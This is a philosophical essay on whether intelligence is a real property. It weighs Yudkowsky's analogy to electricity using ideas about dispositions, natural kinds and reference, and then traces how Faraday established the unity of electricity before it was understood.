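# Is intelligence a real property? How it can be known before there is a theory of it

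## What does it mean to say that intelligence is real?

Intelligence is the usual name for whatever lets a person, an animal or a machine reach its goals across many situations. Psychologists test for it in people, biologists look for it in crows and octopuses, and computer scientists try to build it. None of these fields has a full theory of it, and they do not share a definition. Some researchers think intelligence is a real property of minds, and that science has yet to discover how it works. Others think the word covers a loose collection of skills, or that it makes it harder to describe what people and machines can do.

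The best-known statement of the realist view is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence*, which ends by calling intelligence "as real as electricity". Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

### The argument of the essay

Yudkowsky tells a piece of natural history. Predators with teeth and claws fight prey with shells, horns and venom through countless arms races, and no species wins outright, because each keeps to its own niche. Then a soft-bodied animal appears that has none of these weapons. Its fingers cannot cut stone, its body cannot produce steel or the heat that melts metal, and its hands are far too large to handle DNA. Its descendants nevertheless work metal, edit DNA and leave footprints on the Moon. Without the storytelling, the argument runs as follows:

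1. A species without natural weapons came to dominate the others and to do things that no other species does.
2. One organ, the brain, lies behind feats as unlike each other as growing wheat, curing smallpox and flying to the Moon.
3. Nobody can yet say exactly how the brain does this, but that ignorance is a fact about the people who have it and tells them nothing about the brain.
4. So the power behind the feats is real, as real as electricity.

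Many writers on AI accept Premise 1. In *Superintelligence*, a short piece for the website Edge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) attributes humanity's position to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth. The premise exaggerates a little. Humans throw better than other apes and can run for a long time in the heat because they sweat, so their ancestors were not helpless. But these physical abilities don't explain how humans came to make vaccines.

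Premise 2 is the weak point, because one organ can have several abilities. The liver makes bile, stores sugar and clears toxins, and nobody looks for a single ability behind all three. Yudkowsky also uses the word "intelligence" too broadly. He rejects the idea that it means book learning and counts charisma as part of it, because charisma resides in the brain and not in the kidneys. But panic and the control of breathing also reside in the brain, so location alone can't determine what counts as intelligence.

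Premise 3 answers the objection that a power no one can explain probably doesn't exist. It adds no evidence that intelligence is real, so the case for that depends on the other two premises.

### Four claims in one conclusion

A person who agrees that intelligence is as real as electricity may be agreeing to any of four claims, each stronger than the one before.

The existence claim is that there is a phenomenon here that needs explaining, whatever it turns out to be. It would be false if the apparent pattern disappeared on close inspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) retells such a case from the philosopher Ian Hacking: in the 1990s, after a number of reports of satanic ritual abuse in Great Britain, an independent commission found no evidence for any of the charges. The equivalent for intelligence would be to discover that no system is reliably better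 than another at reaching goals in new situations. That is hard to believe, because humans are reliably better at this than mice.

The unity claim is that intelligence is one property and not a collection of unrelated skills. This claim could be false even if the existence claim is true. Jade, for example, is real, but the name covers two distinct minerals. Intelligence could turn out to be similar if farming and rocketry drew on separate abilities that people happen to have together. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) illustrates the dispute with desert ants, which find their way home by keeping track of the distance and direction they have travelled. This method works well on bare ground but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A defender of unity replies that ants and humans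 solve the same problem, finding a good path under uncertainty, by different means. A critic answers that the problem is the same only in the description chosen by the person comparing them.

The power claim is that having more intelligence causes large differences in what a system can bring about. This could be false even if intelligence were a single thing. People differ in how finely they can tell musical notes apart, but the difference has little effect outside music. Intelligence might matter similarly little if accumulated knowledge and institutions were responsible for most of what Yudkowsky credits to the brain.

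The power of intelligence is also different from its benefit to those who have it. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) grants that the intuitive case for the value of general intelligence is strong, then challenges it using evolutionary biology. Even if the challenge succeeded, it would not refute the claim that intelligence is powerful. If a species destroyed itself with its own inventions, its intelligence would have had very large effects that were bad for the species.

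The last claim, simplicity, is that a compact, precise theory can describe the property. Yudkowsky suggests this without arguing for it when he speaks of "one trick" and compares intelligence to electricity, which has such a theory. The simplicity claim could be false even if intelligence is a single, powerful property, because that property might have no short description. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) suggests this possibility by listing constraints that any general intelligence, human or not, must satisfy. To be listed, a constraint must be necessary for general intelligence, not follow from the others, operate at its own level of description, and have support from at least two independent research traditions. Such a list counts against simplicity only if it is long, since several independent principles can still make up a compact theory.

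The claims are ordered by increasing commitment, not strict logic, since a bundle of unrelated skills could also have enormous effects. In the essay, premise 1 is good evidence that something exists and some evidence that it is powerful. Premise 2 suggests that it is unified, and nothing in the argument bears on whether it is simple.

### Properties and dispositions

A property is any respect in which things can be alike or differ, such as being round or weighing a kilogram. Some properties, which philosophers call dispositions, concern what a thing would do if something happened to it. Sugar is soluble even while it is dry, and a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains that "power", "ability" and "capacity" are other names for the same idea or a similar one.

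Intelligence looks like a disposition too. In a magazine column, the psychologist Denny Borsboom (2024, *Ivory Tower*) suggests that calling Jane intelligent means roughly that she would solve a difficult problem if someone gave her one.

The simplest definition of a disposition has the same form. An object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about. Philosophers have found counterexamples to this definition, and similar ones apply to intelligence. A glass in thick packing material would survive a blow, yet most people would still call it fragile. The packing masks the disposition, much as a prison cell masks the talent of an engineer who has nothing to build with. An object can also meet the definition without having the disposition. In an example from David Lewis, a styrofoam dish is not fragile but would break if struck, because a man who hates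 the sound of styrofoam would hear it and tear the dish apart. Similarly, a pupil who uses a hidden earpiece in an examination can pass for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence.

Some philosophers keep the simple definition by adding the circumstances to it, so that the glass is disposed to break when struck without packing. A similar definition of intelligence would have to state the solver's tools, time and prior knowledge. Either way, performance is evidence of an ability, but a solver can have the ability and perform badly, or perform well without it.

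A disposition normally has a causal basis, the feature that together with the trigger brings about the effect. The causal basis of glass's fragility is its microscopic structure. Anyone can know that glass is fragile without knowing what that structure is, and to that extent premise 3 of the essay is plainly right. Borsboom points out, however, that indefinitely many material constitutions can make a vase fragile, and that there are indefinitely many ways to break one. If intelligence resembles fragility in this respect, a brain and a computer could both have it with nothing in common in their construction, and a search for the one mechanism behind it would fail even though the ability was real.

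Philosophers disagree about whether dispositions are properties in their own right. David Armstrong held that "fragile" is only shorthand for what the laws of nature imply about an object with a certain structure. Dispositionalists hold instead that a property consists in what it disposes things to do. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is negative charge, whose essence on this view is the disposition to attract positive particles and repel negative ones. If they are right, electricity and intelligence are more similar kinds of property than they seem. The four claims don't depend on which side is right, because neither side denies that there is a factual difference between glass and rubber.

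A property has causal power if it has any effect. Control over the world is the narrower ability to change one's surroundings as one wishes. A fever, for example, has causal power but gives the patient no control over anything.

### Natural kinds, latent variables and optimisers

A natural kind is a grouping that reflects how the world is divided and so supports prediction and explanation. Samples of zinc form a natural kind, while a collection of Trajan's Column, the number two and Julius Caesar does not. Culinary vegetables are an intermediate case because the grouping isn't arbitrary but depends on the interests of cooks. Khalidi's *Natural Kinds* (2023) describes real kinds as clusters of properties that reliably occur together. For example, an atom with beryllium's atomic number also has beryllium's ionization energy and atomic radius, so we can infer many of its other properties from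 its atomic number.

"Natural" in "natural kind" means "not arbitrary", so members of a natural kind can be artificial. Synthetic vitamin C belongs to the same kind as the vitamin C in an orange, and the definition allows a kind that includes minds to include machines. Being a capacity and coming in degrees doesn't rule intelligence out either. Khalidi allows for kinds of capacity and sees no reason why a magnitude such as mass should not be a kind, because everything with mass exerts a gravitational pull, whereas objects that weigh exactly one kilogram share little else. Some philosophers also require that there be no smooth transition between kinds, as there is none between chlorine and argon. If "intelligent" is meant to pick out a sharply bounded class of creatures, it probably fails that condition.

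A latent variable is a quantity that researchers don't observe directly but infer from patterns in what they do observe. A doctor, for example, infers the severity of an infection from fever, aches and fatigue that rise and fall together. Here the hidden quantity causes the symptoms. A price index also summarises many things that move together, but it doesn't push up the price of bread. The dispute over the general factor in human test scores is largely about whether it causes the scores, as an infection causes symptoms, or only summarises them, as a price index does.

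*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) formalizes the distinction. Let f(t) be how well a system M performs on task t, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system's generality is the average of f(t) over all the tasks in its environment. Calculating this average requires no assumptions about what lies inside the system. The realist adds a hidden list of k numbers, I(M), and a function g for each task that converts the list into a performance, so that f(t) = g(I(M)). In the paper's example, a robot must play handball, badminton and polo, and an engineer can aim for good average play without supposing that the robot has any "athletic intelligence".

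That is right, but the realist formula is a very weak claim unless k is restricted. With three sports, a list of three numbers, one for skill at each sport, fits any performance. The unity claim becomes substantive when the list is much shorter than the list of tasks, and it is strongest when one number is enough.

An optimiser is a process that pushes the world towards outcomes that rank high by some ordering. People, chess programs and natural selection are all optimisers. We can sometimes predict the outcome an optimiser will reach without predicting the steps it will take. For example, someone who cannot guess a grandmaster's next move can still be confident that the grandmaster will beat a beginner. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky recalls that he had been looking to the human brain for inspiration, and that he saw he had been a fool when he grasped the general notion of an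 optimization process. The notion lets us compare humans with the process that produced them. Natural selection took a very long time to produce wings, while humans came to fly across continents without evolving any.

### Which sense of "real" each claim needs

People call a thing real for at least three reasons. It may exist regardless of how anyone classifies it, as zinc does. It may affect what happens. Money does so on a vast scale, although, as Yudkowsky remarks, it exists only because people keep believing in it. Or the thing may only be useful for prediction, as a falling barometer helps predict a storm it does not cause.

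The existence claim requires only that intelligence be useful for prediction. If knowing that a system is intelligent helps us predict whether it will cope with an unfamiliar problem, then there is something to explain, even if the explanation involves six separate mechanisms. Usefulness is not enough for the unity claim, which requires a grouping that holds independently of how people sort things. The word "jade", for example, can be useful to a trader even though it names two minerals. The power claim requires causation, so a score that predicted success without measuring a cause of it, as a barometer predicts rain, would not support the claim. The simplicity claim requires that the property be independent of our classifications and also appear in exact general statements, as mass does in the law of gravitation.

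Usefulness can still be evidence for the stronger senses. Khalidi sets out the standard argument that if a category helps scientists predict, explain and control things, it would be a fluke for it to match no real division in the world. Anti-realists reply that scientists once trusted many categories that they later dropped. The philosopher John Dupré's work on classification raises a further difficulty for intelligence. He holds that the world has many real divisions that cut across one another, so cooks' and botanists' ways of sorting lilies and onions can be equally legitimate. On his view, evidence that "intelligence" marks a real grouping would not rule out other, equally real groupings of the same abilities.

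### The main camps

Realists about general intelligence think it is a single ability that different systems have to different degrees. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for example, define it as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Pluralists think there are many abilities, each suited to its own surroundings and with no common scale, as in Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences. A third group, including Dhar and colleagues, thinks the word "intelligence" is misleading and would rather measure how broadly and reliably a system performs.

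Much of the disagreement between realists and pluralists is only about whether intelligence is one thing. Oldenburg and colleagues use "realism" for the belief that intelligence exists and is one thing, but they acknowledge in a footnote that the two claims can be separated. A pluralist can therefore fully accept that intelligence exists. The problem for pluralists is that if every strategy that keeps a species alive counts as a form of intelligence, then every surviving species has intelligence and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Oldenburg and colleagues make this argument and suggest that pluralists would do better to talk about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to others.

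Some data support the third camp. Dhar and colleagues compared language models' results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles meant to test general problem-solving, with their standing on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. People did not reliably prefer the models that did better on the puzzles. This is modest evidence, because people's preferences are a poor guide to what a system can achieve. Even a much stronger result, in which models ranked differently across many good tests, would count against the unity claim but not the existence claim.

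## Can a word refer to something no one can yet define?

A thing can exist before anyone can define it or explain how it works. People drank water for thousands of years before any chemist knew its composition. So the simplest argument against the reality of intelligence, that nobody can define or explain it, doesn't show that it doesn't exist. A better argument is that a word nobody can define may not have enough meaning for anyone to say anything true or false with it.

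### What the blank map proves

Yudkowsky sums up his reply to the simple argument, the third premise of his essay, in a metaphor: "A blank map does not correspond to a blank territory." A cartographer leaves an unknown region blank, but any rivers and hills there still exist.

The white patch on the map isn't evidence of rivers and hills either, since the area may be open sea. Someone who believed in telepathy could use the same sentence about maps. They would be right that the lack of an explanation doesn't refute telepathy, but the sentence would give them no evidence that telepathy exists.

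Failure to define something can still be evidence that it isn't real, if people have searched long and well for a definition. Keith Adams, who was at Facebook's AI research laboratory when it started, comes close to making this argument. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, writes that attempts to give the word a fixed technical meaning have a history of failure. He suggests that "intelligence" may refer to a "god-of-the-gaps", because people stop calling a mental process intelligence once they can systematise and measure it. For example, compilers and heuristic search both used to count as AI.

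People do talk this way, but there is another explanation. They may have treated success at some task as a sign of a more general ability, then found that a narrow program could succeed without that ability. If so, they had good reason to change their minds about the program, as a prospector does on learning that a yellow lump is pyrite.

In using the map metaphor, Yudkowsky also assumes that the word "intelligence" already refers to a phenomenon, since a cartographer can't be ignorant about a region without having some region in mind. A critic can dispute that assumption.

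### The objection from vagueness

Suppose somebody says that Lisbon is more florbish than Oslo. Learning more about the two cities wouldn't help anyone check this, because "florbish" has no settled content and the sentence is neither true nor false. If "intelligence" were like that, it would be a mistake even to ask whether intelligence is real.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski raised a milder form of this worry in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, under the heading "The Argument From Wooly Definitions". He lists five things that "general intelligence" can mean: human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, the ability to model human behaviour, proficiency with language, and the ability to predict the future correctly. He adds that we can define intelligence only by pointing to ourselves, so we don't know whether it is a quantity that can be maximised. He suggests that human-level intelligence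 might be a trade-off, and that a much smarter being might be crippled by despair.

Cegłowski doesn't conclude that intelligence is unreal, and doing so would undermine his other arguments, which rely on the word. For example, he argues that Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier despite his "overpowering advantage in intelligence". This argument only makes sense if Hawking really was more intelligent than the cat.

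MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) treats the objection as a charge of equivocation, which means arguing from A to B and from B to C while using "B" in two senses. It replies that a vague term isn't the same as an ambiguous one, and that the debate hardly changes if people stop using the phrase "general intelligence". Humans are better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines. The abilities humans use for these tasks must have evolved to solve other problems, and the brain has no separate modules for marine engineering, particle physics and biochemistry. So some problem-solving abilities are much more general than others.

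Facing the Intelligence Explosion's *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* also recommends that people who disagree about intelligence drop the word and say what they mean by it, such as "problem-solving ability". The method is named after a party game in which players must describe a thing without using the obvious words.

We can test a statement about intelligence by trying to replace it with a more specific claim. "Humans are more intelligent than mice" passes, because we can replace it with a claim about how many kinds of unfamiliar problem each species can solve. "A machine could be a thousand times more intelligent than Einstein" fails, because it might mean that the machine would think a thousand times faster or that it would make a thousand times as many discoveries, which are different claims. The word "intelligence" can therefore be useful even though some statements that use it are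 too vague.

MIRI's reply also doesn't answer Cegłowski's point about quantity, because the existence of general abilities doesn't show that they can keep increasing. MIRI does say that more working memory and faster thinking help people with almost all demanding mental tasks. If so, some ingredients of intelligence vary in amount, but that claim concerns differences within the human range, and Cegłowski's worry is about what happens far outside it.

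Adams is stricter and demands a solid concept from mathematics, information theory or computer science. He says that none corresponds to intelligence, so nobody can prove theorems about it, calculate its limits or test whether a system has it. He would prefer to talk about hardness, a term from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory a problem requires. One hard problem is finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. For a large group of such problems, computer scientists can check an answer efficiently but know no efficient way to find one. Most of them believe, without proof, that no such way exists, which would mean that even a very clever solver could not have one.

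This goes too far as a description of mathematics, since Legg and Hutter, among others, have proposed formal definitions of intelligence. Even if all of those definitions fail, a word can have content without being technical. Adams himself writes that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, is "a lot smarter" than almost all of us, and he plainly means this to be true. Hardness also can't replace the word "intelligence". A problem that is hard for every possible computer is hard for both mice and mathematicians, so hardness can't describe the difference between them.

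The history of hardness even supports the other side. According to Adams, early programmers came across problems that looked straightforward but that they could find no efficient way to solve. They noticed that there was something to explain before they had the theory that defined it.

### How pointing can replace a definition

According to an older view of meaning, every word goes with a description and applies to whatever fits it. "Gold" might mean "yellow metal", for example. If all words worked like this, nobody could talk about a thing without being able to describe it well enough to single it out. In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that names for natural kinds work differently:

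1. Someone points at a sample, such as the liquid in a lake, and gives it a name.
2. The name applies to anything with the same underlying nature as the sample, even if nobody knows what that nature is.
3. Other people learn the name from those who already use it. They recognise ordinary cases by a stereotype, which for water is a clear, drinkable liquid, but the stereotype doesn't determine what the name applies to.
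4. Scientists may later discover the underlying nature, and can then correct everyone else's use of the name.

Encyclopedia.com's entry on natural kinds explains that a competent speaker will defer to experts in doubtful cases, which Putnam called the division of linguistic labour.

Putnam (1973) defended this picture with a thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours, where the liquid in lakes and taps looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, shortened to XYZ. As Cohen (2008) explains, Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth are in the same psychological state when they think about what each calls "water", yet Oscar refers to H<sub>2</sub>O and his double refers to XYZ. What a word applies to therefore depends on the speaker's surroundings as well as on what is in the speaker's head.

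People who lived before modern chemistry could say true and false things about water. They had samples of it, and the samples had enough in common for chemists to find a single answer to what water is. A word can therefore refer to something before anyone can define it. If "intelligence" works as "water" did, people can talk about intelligence now and work out its nature later.

### What pointing cannot settle

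Speakers also applied the word "jade" to samples that they assumed had a common nature, but the samples came from two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. According to Longy, in *Do we need two notions of natural kind to account for the history of "jade"?*, the word had all the features of a natural-kind term until the 1860s. Speakers could have kept the name for only one of the minerals, but they went on using it for both. Longy concludes that we need to distinguish scientific kinds from common ones.

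Nothing in the act of pointing could have told anyone whether they were in the position of the people who named water or of those who named jade. The philosopher Nathan Salmon has made a related criticism of attempts to draw conclusions about the nature of things from the theory of reference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example:

1. Necessarily, something is water if and only if it is the same substance as this sample.
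2. This sample has the chemical structure H<sub>2</sub>O.
3. Being the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure.
4. So, necessarily, all water has the chemical structure H<sub>2</sub>O.

Salmon objects that step 3 is a significant assumption about substances, not part of the theory of reference, and that the conclusion depends on it. A similar argument about intelligence would need the premise that two systems have the same ability only if they share an underlying mechanism. A pluralist about intelligence would reject that premise, and being able to point to intelligent beings doesn't help defend it.

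Pointing can also fail completely. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet, later named Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. The anomaly was real, but the planet did not exist, and Einstein later explained the orbit with general relativity. Le Verrier had no planet to point at, so he picked it out as whatever was disturbing Mercury. "Intelligence" is partly like this, because nobody can point at an ability directly. We point at a person and mean whatever in that person accounts for certain feats. The feats must have some explanation, but it may be several things, or something other than an ability of the individual.

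### What is the sample of intelligence?

Yudkowsky and Cegłowski both take human beings as their sample of intelligence. Yudkowsky's archetype is "a human being, period", and Cegłowski thinks we can only point to ourselves. But a human being is a sample of many things at once: a mammal, a user of language, an animal with hands, a creature that learns from its elders. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because it isn't clear whether the speaker is pointing to a human being as a mammal, as a user of language, or as something else.

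Putnam's answer, as Hacking (2007) shows in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same as Kripke's*, is that two liquids are the same if they agree in important physical properties, and that what counts as important depends on our interests. Normally the important properties are what a thing consists of and how its parts produce its familiar characteristics. But interests can vary, so whether a lump containing a single isotope of iron is the same substance as ordinary iron may depend on why someone is asking. Hacking contrasts Putnam's emphasis on interest with Kripke's emphasis on essence.

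With water, people's usual interest and a few contrast cases leave little doubt about what the word refers to. If someone points at a lake and says that sand, air and olive oil are something else, the listener can tell that "water" doesn't just mean "stuff" or "liquid". With intelligence, different contrast cases suggest different properties. Comparing a human with a mouse rules out being a mammal, but leaves a larger brain, language, hands and a store of inherited knowledge. Comparing an adult with a toddler rules out belonging to the human species, but leaves maturity and years of learning. The feature that separates adults from toddlers may not be the one that separates humans from mice.

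More samples would narrow the choice. A crow that solves an unfamiliar puzzle has neither hands nor language, so if crows belong in the sample, "intelligence" can't mean having either one. But to include the crow, we must already think that it is doing the same kind of thing as a person who solves a puzzle. The circle isn't vicious, because people can revise their samples as they learn, as they did when they stopped counting pyrite as gold. But it does make a sample of intelligence much less secure than a bucket of water is as a sample of water.

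The "underlying nature" of the sample might be a function rather than a structure. Functionalists such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor define mental kinds by what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts such kinds with jade. A stone that contains neither jadeite nor nephrite is not jade, even if it looks like jade, whereas a mental kind, like fragility, is not limited to particular materials. If biologists found that crows and humans solve problems by unrelated mechanisms, someone who took intelligence to be a structure would conclude that the word covers two different things, as "jade" covers two minerals, while a functionalist would conclude that there are two ways of being intelligent. The functionalist would still have to say which function counts, which is most of what a definition of intelligence requires.

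### Intelligence as a bundle of correlations

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks most words don't need an underlying nature to refer to. In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), he describes concepts as bundles of useful correlations. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and gripping, which requires no essence of strength. We don't list these claims separately because they are nearly always true or false together. But Tyson might beat Arnold Schwarzenegger at some of these and lose at others, and then there may be no fact about which man is stronger.

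Alexander treats intelligence the same way. Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler because he was better at arithmetic, riddles, reading and learning mechanical principles. There may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

This is a better reply to the vagueness objection than the map metaphor because it identifies what would make the objection succeed. Alexander says we could fairly drop the word "strength" if arm strength were unrelated to grip strength and neither were related to winning fights. For intelligence, he gives a correlation of 0.72 between scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university admissions test, and compares it with a correlation of 0.76 between the grip strengths of a person's two hands. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) Squaring each figure gives the share of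 variation in one measurement that the other accounts for, which is about 52% for the test scores and 58% for the hands.

The comparison is uneven because gripping with the left hand and gripping with the right are the same task. A correlation between arm and leg strength would be a fairer match for verbal and mathematical skill. This difference seems to help Alexander's argument, since two different mental skills correlate almost as closely as two hands doing the same thing. But both parts of the SAT are written tests that reward reading and schooling, so they may be less different than their names suggest.

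Correlations also leave many exceptions. Alexander mentions that the chess champion Garry Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test. He thinks it is right to be surprised both that the best chess player in the world did not score higher and that someone selected only for chess reached the 99th percentile.

A more serious difficulty, raised by a critic of his post, is that the abilities in a bundle can correlate in one population but not in another. A "football quotient", for example, might combine a written test and a physical test. Among people the two scores would probably correlate, because those who play football tend to know the rules. GPT-4 might do very well on the written test but could not take the physical one, while a trained monkey would show the opposite pattern. According to the critic, human abilities correlate largely because nearly all humans have sight, long-term memory and language,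 and an AI system need not have all three. Whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car is therefore not a good question.

Alexander can accept much of this. His account allows that some comparisons have no answer, and comparing the car with the language model may be like comparing Einstein with Beethoven. A defender can add that computing power and training data improve many abilities of an AI system together, and might link those abilities in machines as shared biology does in people. But the objection limits what the SAT figure can show. The figure is evidence that "intelligence" is a useful word for comparing people, and each new group of systems needs its own evidence. A correlation also doesn't show whether the abilities go together because of one cause or many. Philosophers have more developed theories of such property clusters.

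### What people mean when they call someone smart

Ordinary speakers used the word "intelligence" long before psychologists or AI researchers did. The philosopher Devin Sanchez Curry has examined studies from many cultures of how ordinary people use it. According to Curry (2021), in *Street Smarts*, to be intelligent in the everyday sense is to be comparatively good at solving intellectual problems that the person making the judgement thinks worth solving.

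His main example comes from the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko, who studied children in Usenge, Kenya. More than 95% of the children have parasitic illnesses, and they treat themselves and others with herbal medicines. The researchers tested how well the children knew and could use these remedies, and also gave them standard intelligence tests. Skill with the remedies did not correlate with scores for abstract reasoning, and it correlated negatively with scores on a vocabulary test in English, the language of the local school. Many families there place little value on Western schooling, and some people refuse to take keen pupils as apprentices.

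Curry imagines a child from Usenge. Her uncle calls her smart, and an American teacher calls her unintelligent. He thinks neither is mistaken. The child's abilities don't depend on who is judging, but they count as intelligence only relative to someone's view of which problems matter. Curry borrows the term "real patterns" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett for abilities of this kind. He therefore rejects Sternberg's remark that intelligence "really is nothing in particular", but accepts that people invented the concept to explain why some people do better than others.

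The account fits the evidence about ordinary speech well. It also explains why pointing at a person is an uncertain way to give the word a meaning, because the uncle and the teacher can point at the same child and have different abilities in mind. The account doesn't rule out a single cause behind the different everyday kinds of intelligence. Curry says that working memory might underlie all of them, and he formally takes no position on what the general factor in test scores measures. He claims that ordinary speakers aren't guessing about such mechanisms when they call someone smart.

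Everyday intelligence in Curry's sense is also a comparison between people, so it doesn't fit Yudkowsky's claim well. If everyone became twice as good at solving every problem, people would rank the same relative to each other, but the species could do far more. Yudkowsky is comparing humans with other animals, and there the choice of interpreter matters less. The uncle and the teacher disagree about the child, but both would rank her far above a mouse on almost any problem they care about. However, both are human, and they probably wouldn't consider it an intellectual problem to find a moth in the dark by its echo, as bats do every night.

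## What was established about electricity before it was understood?

Yudkowsky compares intelligence, which nobody can yet fully explain, with electricity, which physicists can explain. The comparison is more useful if we consider what people knew about electricity in 1750 or 1830, when they could produce and store it but did not know what it was.

### What people knew at each date

| Date | What people could do or measure | What they could not yet explain |
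|---|---|---|
| 1600 | William Gilbert finds that glass, sulphur and many gems attract light objects when rubbed, as amber does | Why rubbing has this effect |
| 1729 | Stephen Gray sends the effect along hundreds of feet of thread, and finds that some materials carry it and others don't | Why materials differ in this way |
| 1745–46 | The Leyden jar stores electricity and releases it as a shock | Where in the jar the electricity sits |
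| 1752 | Experimenters draw sparks from storm clouds by a method that Benjamin Franklin proposed, and lightning rods follow | Whether there is one electric fluid or two |
| 1785 | Charles-Augustin de Coulomb measures the force between two charges | How the force crosses empty space |
| 1800 | Alessandro Volta's pile, the first battery, gives a steady current | Whether the current comes from chemical reactions or from the mere contact of metals |
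| 1827 | Georg Ohm relates the current in a wire to voltage and resistance | What it is that flows |
| 1831 | Michael Faraday produces a current by moving a magnet near a coil of wire | How a magnet acts on a wire it doesn't touch |
| 1837–44 | Telegraphs carry messages in Britain and the United States | How signals behave in very long undersea cables |
| 1865 | James Clerk Maxwell's equations cover electricity, magnetism and light | What electric charge is |
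| 1897 | J. J. Thomson identifies a charged particle far lighter than any atom, the electron | Why electrons move freely in copper but not in glass |

The last entry in the table is a new form of Gray's puzzle from 1729. Physicists solved it around 1930 with quantum mechanics. By then, people had been using batteries for 130 years and electric lamps for fifty. Electricity came to be understood gradually, not at a single date.

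These investigators did have theories, some of them partly right. Franklin thought electricity was a fluid that rubbing moved from one body to another without creating or destroying any, and physics still holds that the total never changes. He hoped a pointed rod would quietly drain a storm cloud's charge, but added that if lightning did strike, the rod would carry it safely to the ground. Rods work mainly in the second way, and they protected churches regardless of which explanation the builders believed.

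An exact law can also come before an explanation. According to Coulomb, the force between two charges is F = kq₁q₂/r², where q₁ and q₂ are the charges, r is the distance between them and k is a constant. Doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter. The formula holds whether charge is an amount of fluid or a number of particles.

### Faraday's test of unity

None of this settled whether electricity was one thing. By the 1830s people could get electrical effects from friction, batteries, moving magnets, heated junctions between two metals, and fish such as the torpedo and the electric eel. Faraday (1833), in the third series of his *Experimental Researches in Electricity*, wrote that most natural philosophers thought all these sources produced the same electricity, but that several competent ones still had doubts. Humphry Davy had expected animal electricity to be a distinct kind.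 His brother John suggested that electrical power might be "not a simple power, but a combination of powers", combined differently in each source. Pluralists about intelligence take much the same position as John Davy.

Faraday compared sources of electricity by their effects, without trying to settle what electricity is. He grouped the effects under eight headings: shocks and other effects on animals, moving a magnetic needle, making magnets, sparks, heating, chemical decomposition, attraction and repulsion, and discharge through hot air. He used "current" to mean "anything progressive", whether one fluid, two fluids moving in opposite directions, or only vibrations. He admitted that "intensity", roughly what we now call voltage, was difficult to define strictly.

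| Source | Effects on record in 1833 | Effects added by 1838 | Effects only inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | All eight | | |
| Friction | All eight | | |
| Moving magnet | All except hot air | | Hot air |
| Heat | Effects on animals, moving a needle | Making magnets, sparks, heating, chemical decomposition | Attraction, hot air |
| Electric fish | Effects on animals, moving a needle, making magnets, chemical decomposition | Sparks, heating | Attraction, hot air |

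Electricity from friction gave the most trouble. A friction machine produced fine sparks, but hardly anyone could use one to move a magnetic needle. Colladon of Geneva had reported success in 1826, but others had failed to repeat it. Faraday charged fifteen Leyden jars with about forty turns of his machine, then discharged them through four feet of wet thread, which slowed the current, and through a galvanometer, an instrument in which a current moves a magnetic needle. The needle moved, and by timing further discharges to match its swings, he drove it more than 40 degrees to each side. When he reversed the connections, it moved the other way. He had surrounded the instrument with grounded tinfoil to make sure that the charge was not simply attracting the needle. He later got the same result with copper wire in place of the thread, so the thread was unnecessary.

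Faraday was equally strict about evidence that favoured his own view. William Hyde Wollaston had used a friction machine to decompose water, and people often cited this as proof that electricity from friction has the same chemical power as electricity from a battery. But a battery produces hydrogen at one wire and oxygen at the other, while in Wollaston's experiment both gases came from each wire. Faraday pointed out that if a finger replaced one wire, the other still produced gas, so the wires were not working as a pair. He rejected this experiment as proof and relied on others, including one in which twenty turns of the machine coated one of two platinum wires with copper from a solution and left the other unchanged.

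In 1833 eleven of the forty combinations of source and effect were still blank. Faraday thought the sources were too low in intensity to produce the missing effects. That explanation could have excused almost any failure, but he could test it by deliberately weakening electricity from friction. A battery of 140 pairs of plates had given no detectable current when he tried to discharge it through the air from sharp points. When he charged his Leyden jars with electricity from friction to the same low intensity, they failed in the same way.

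By 1838 Faraday and other experimenters had filled six of the blanks. One was for the spark from the electric eel. In 1833 he had not counted this spark because he had found only second-hand reports of it and could not trace the originals. He later produced one himself, and the fifteenth series of the *Experimental Researches* deals with the eel's electric force. He filled the remaining five blanks by inference, arguing that if a source can send a spark through cold air, its electricity must be intense enough to attract objects and to cross hot air.

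Even a full table would not have refuted John Davy, since different mixtures of powers could have the same list of effects. Faraday's best evidence came from looking for an exchange rate between friction and batteries:

1. He put the charge from thirty turns of the machine into eight jars, and then the same charge into fifteen. The intensity was lower when the charge was spread over more jars, but the needle moved equally far. The needle therefore measured the quantity of electricity, whatever its intensity.
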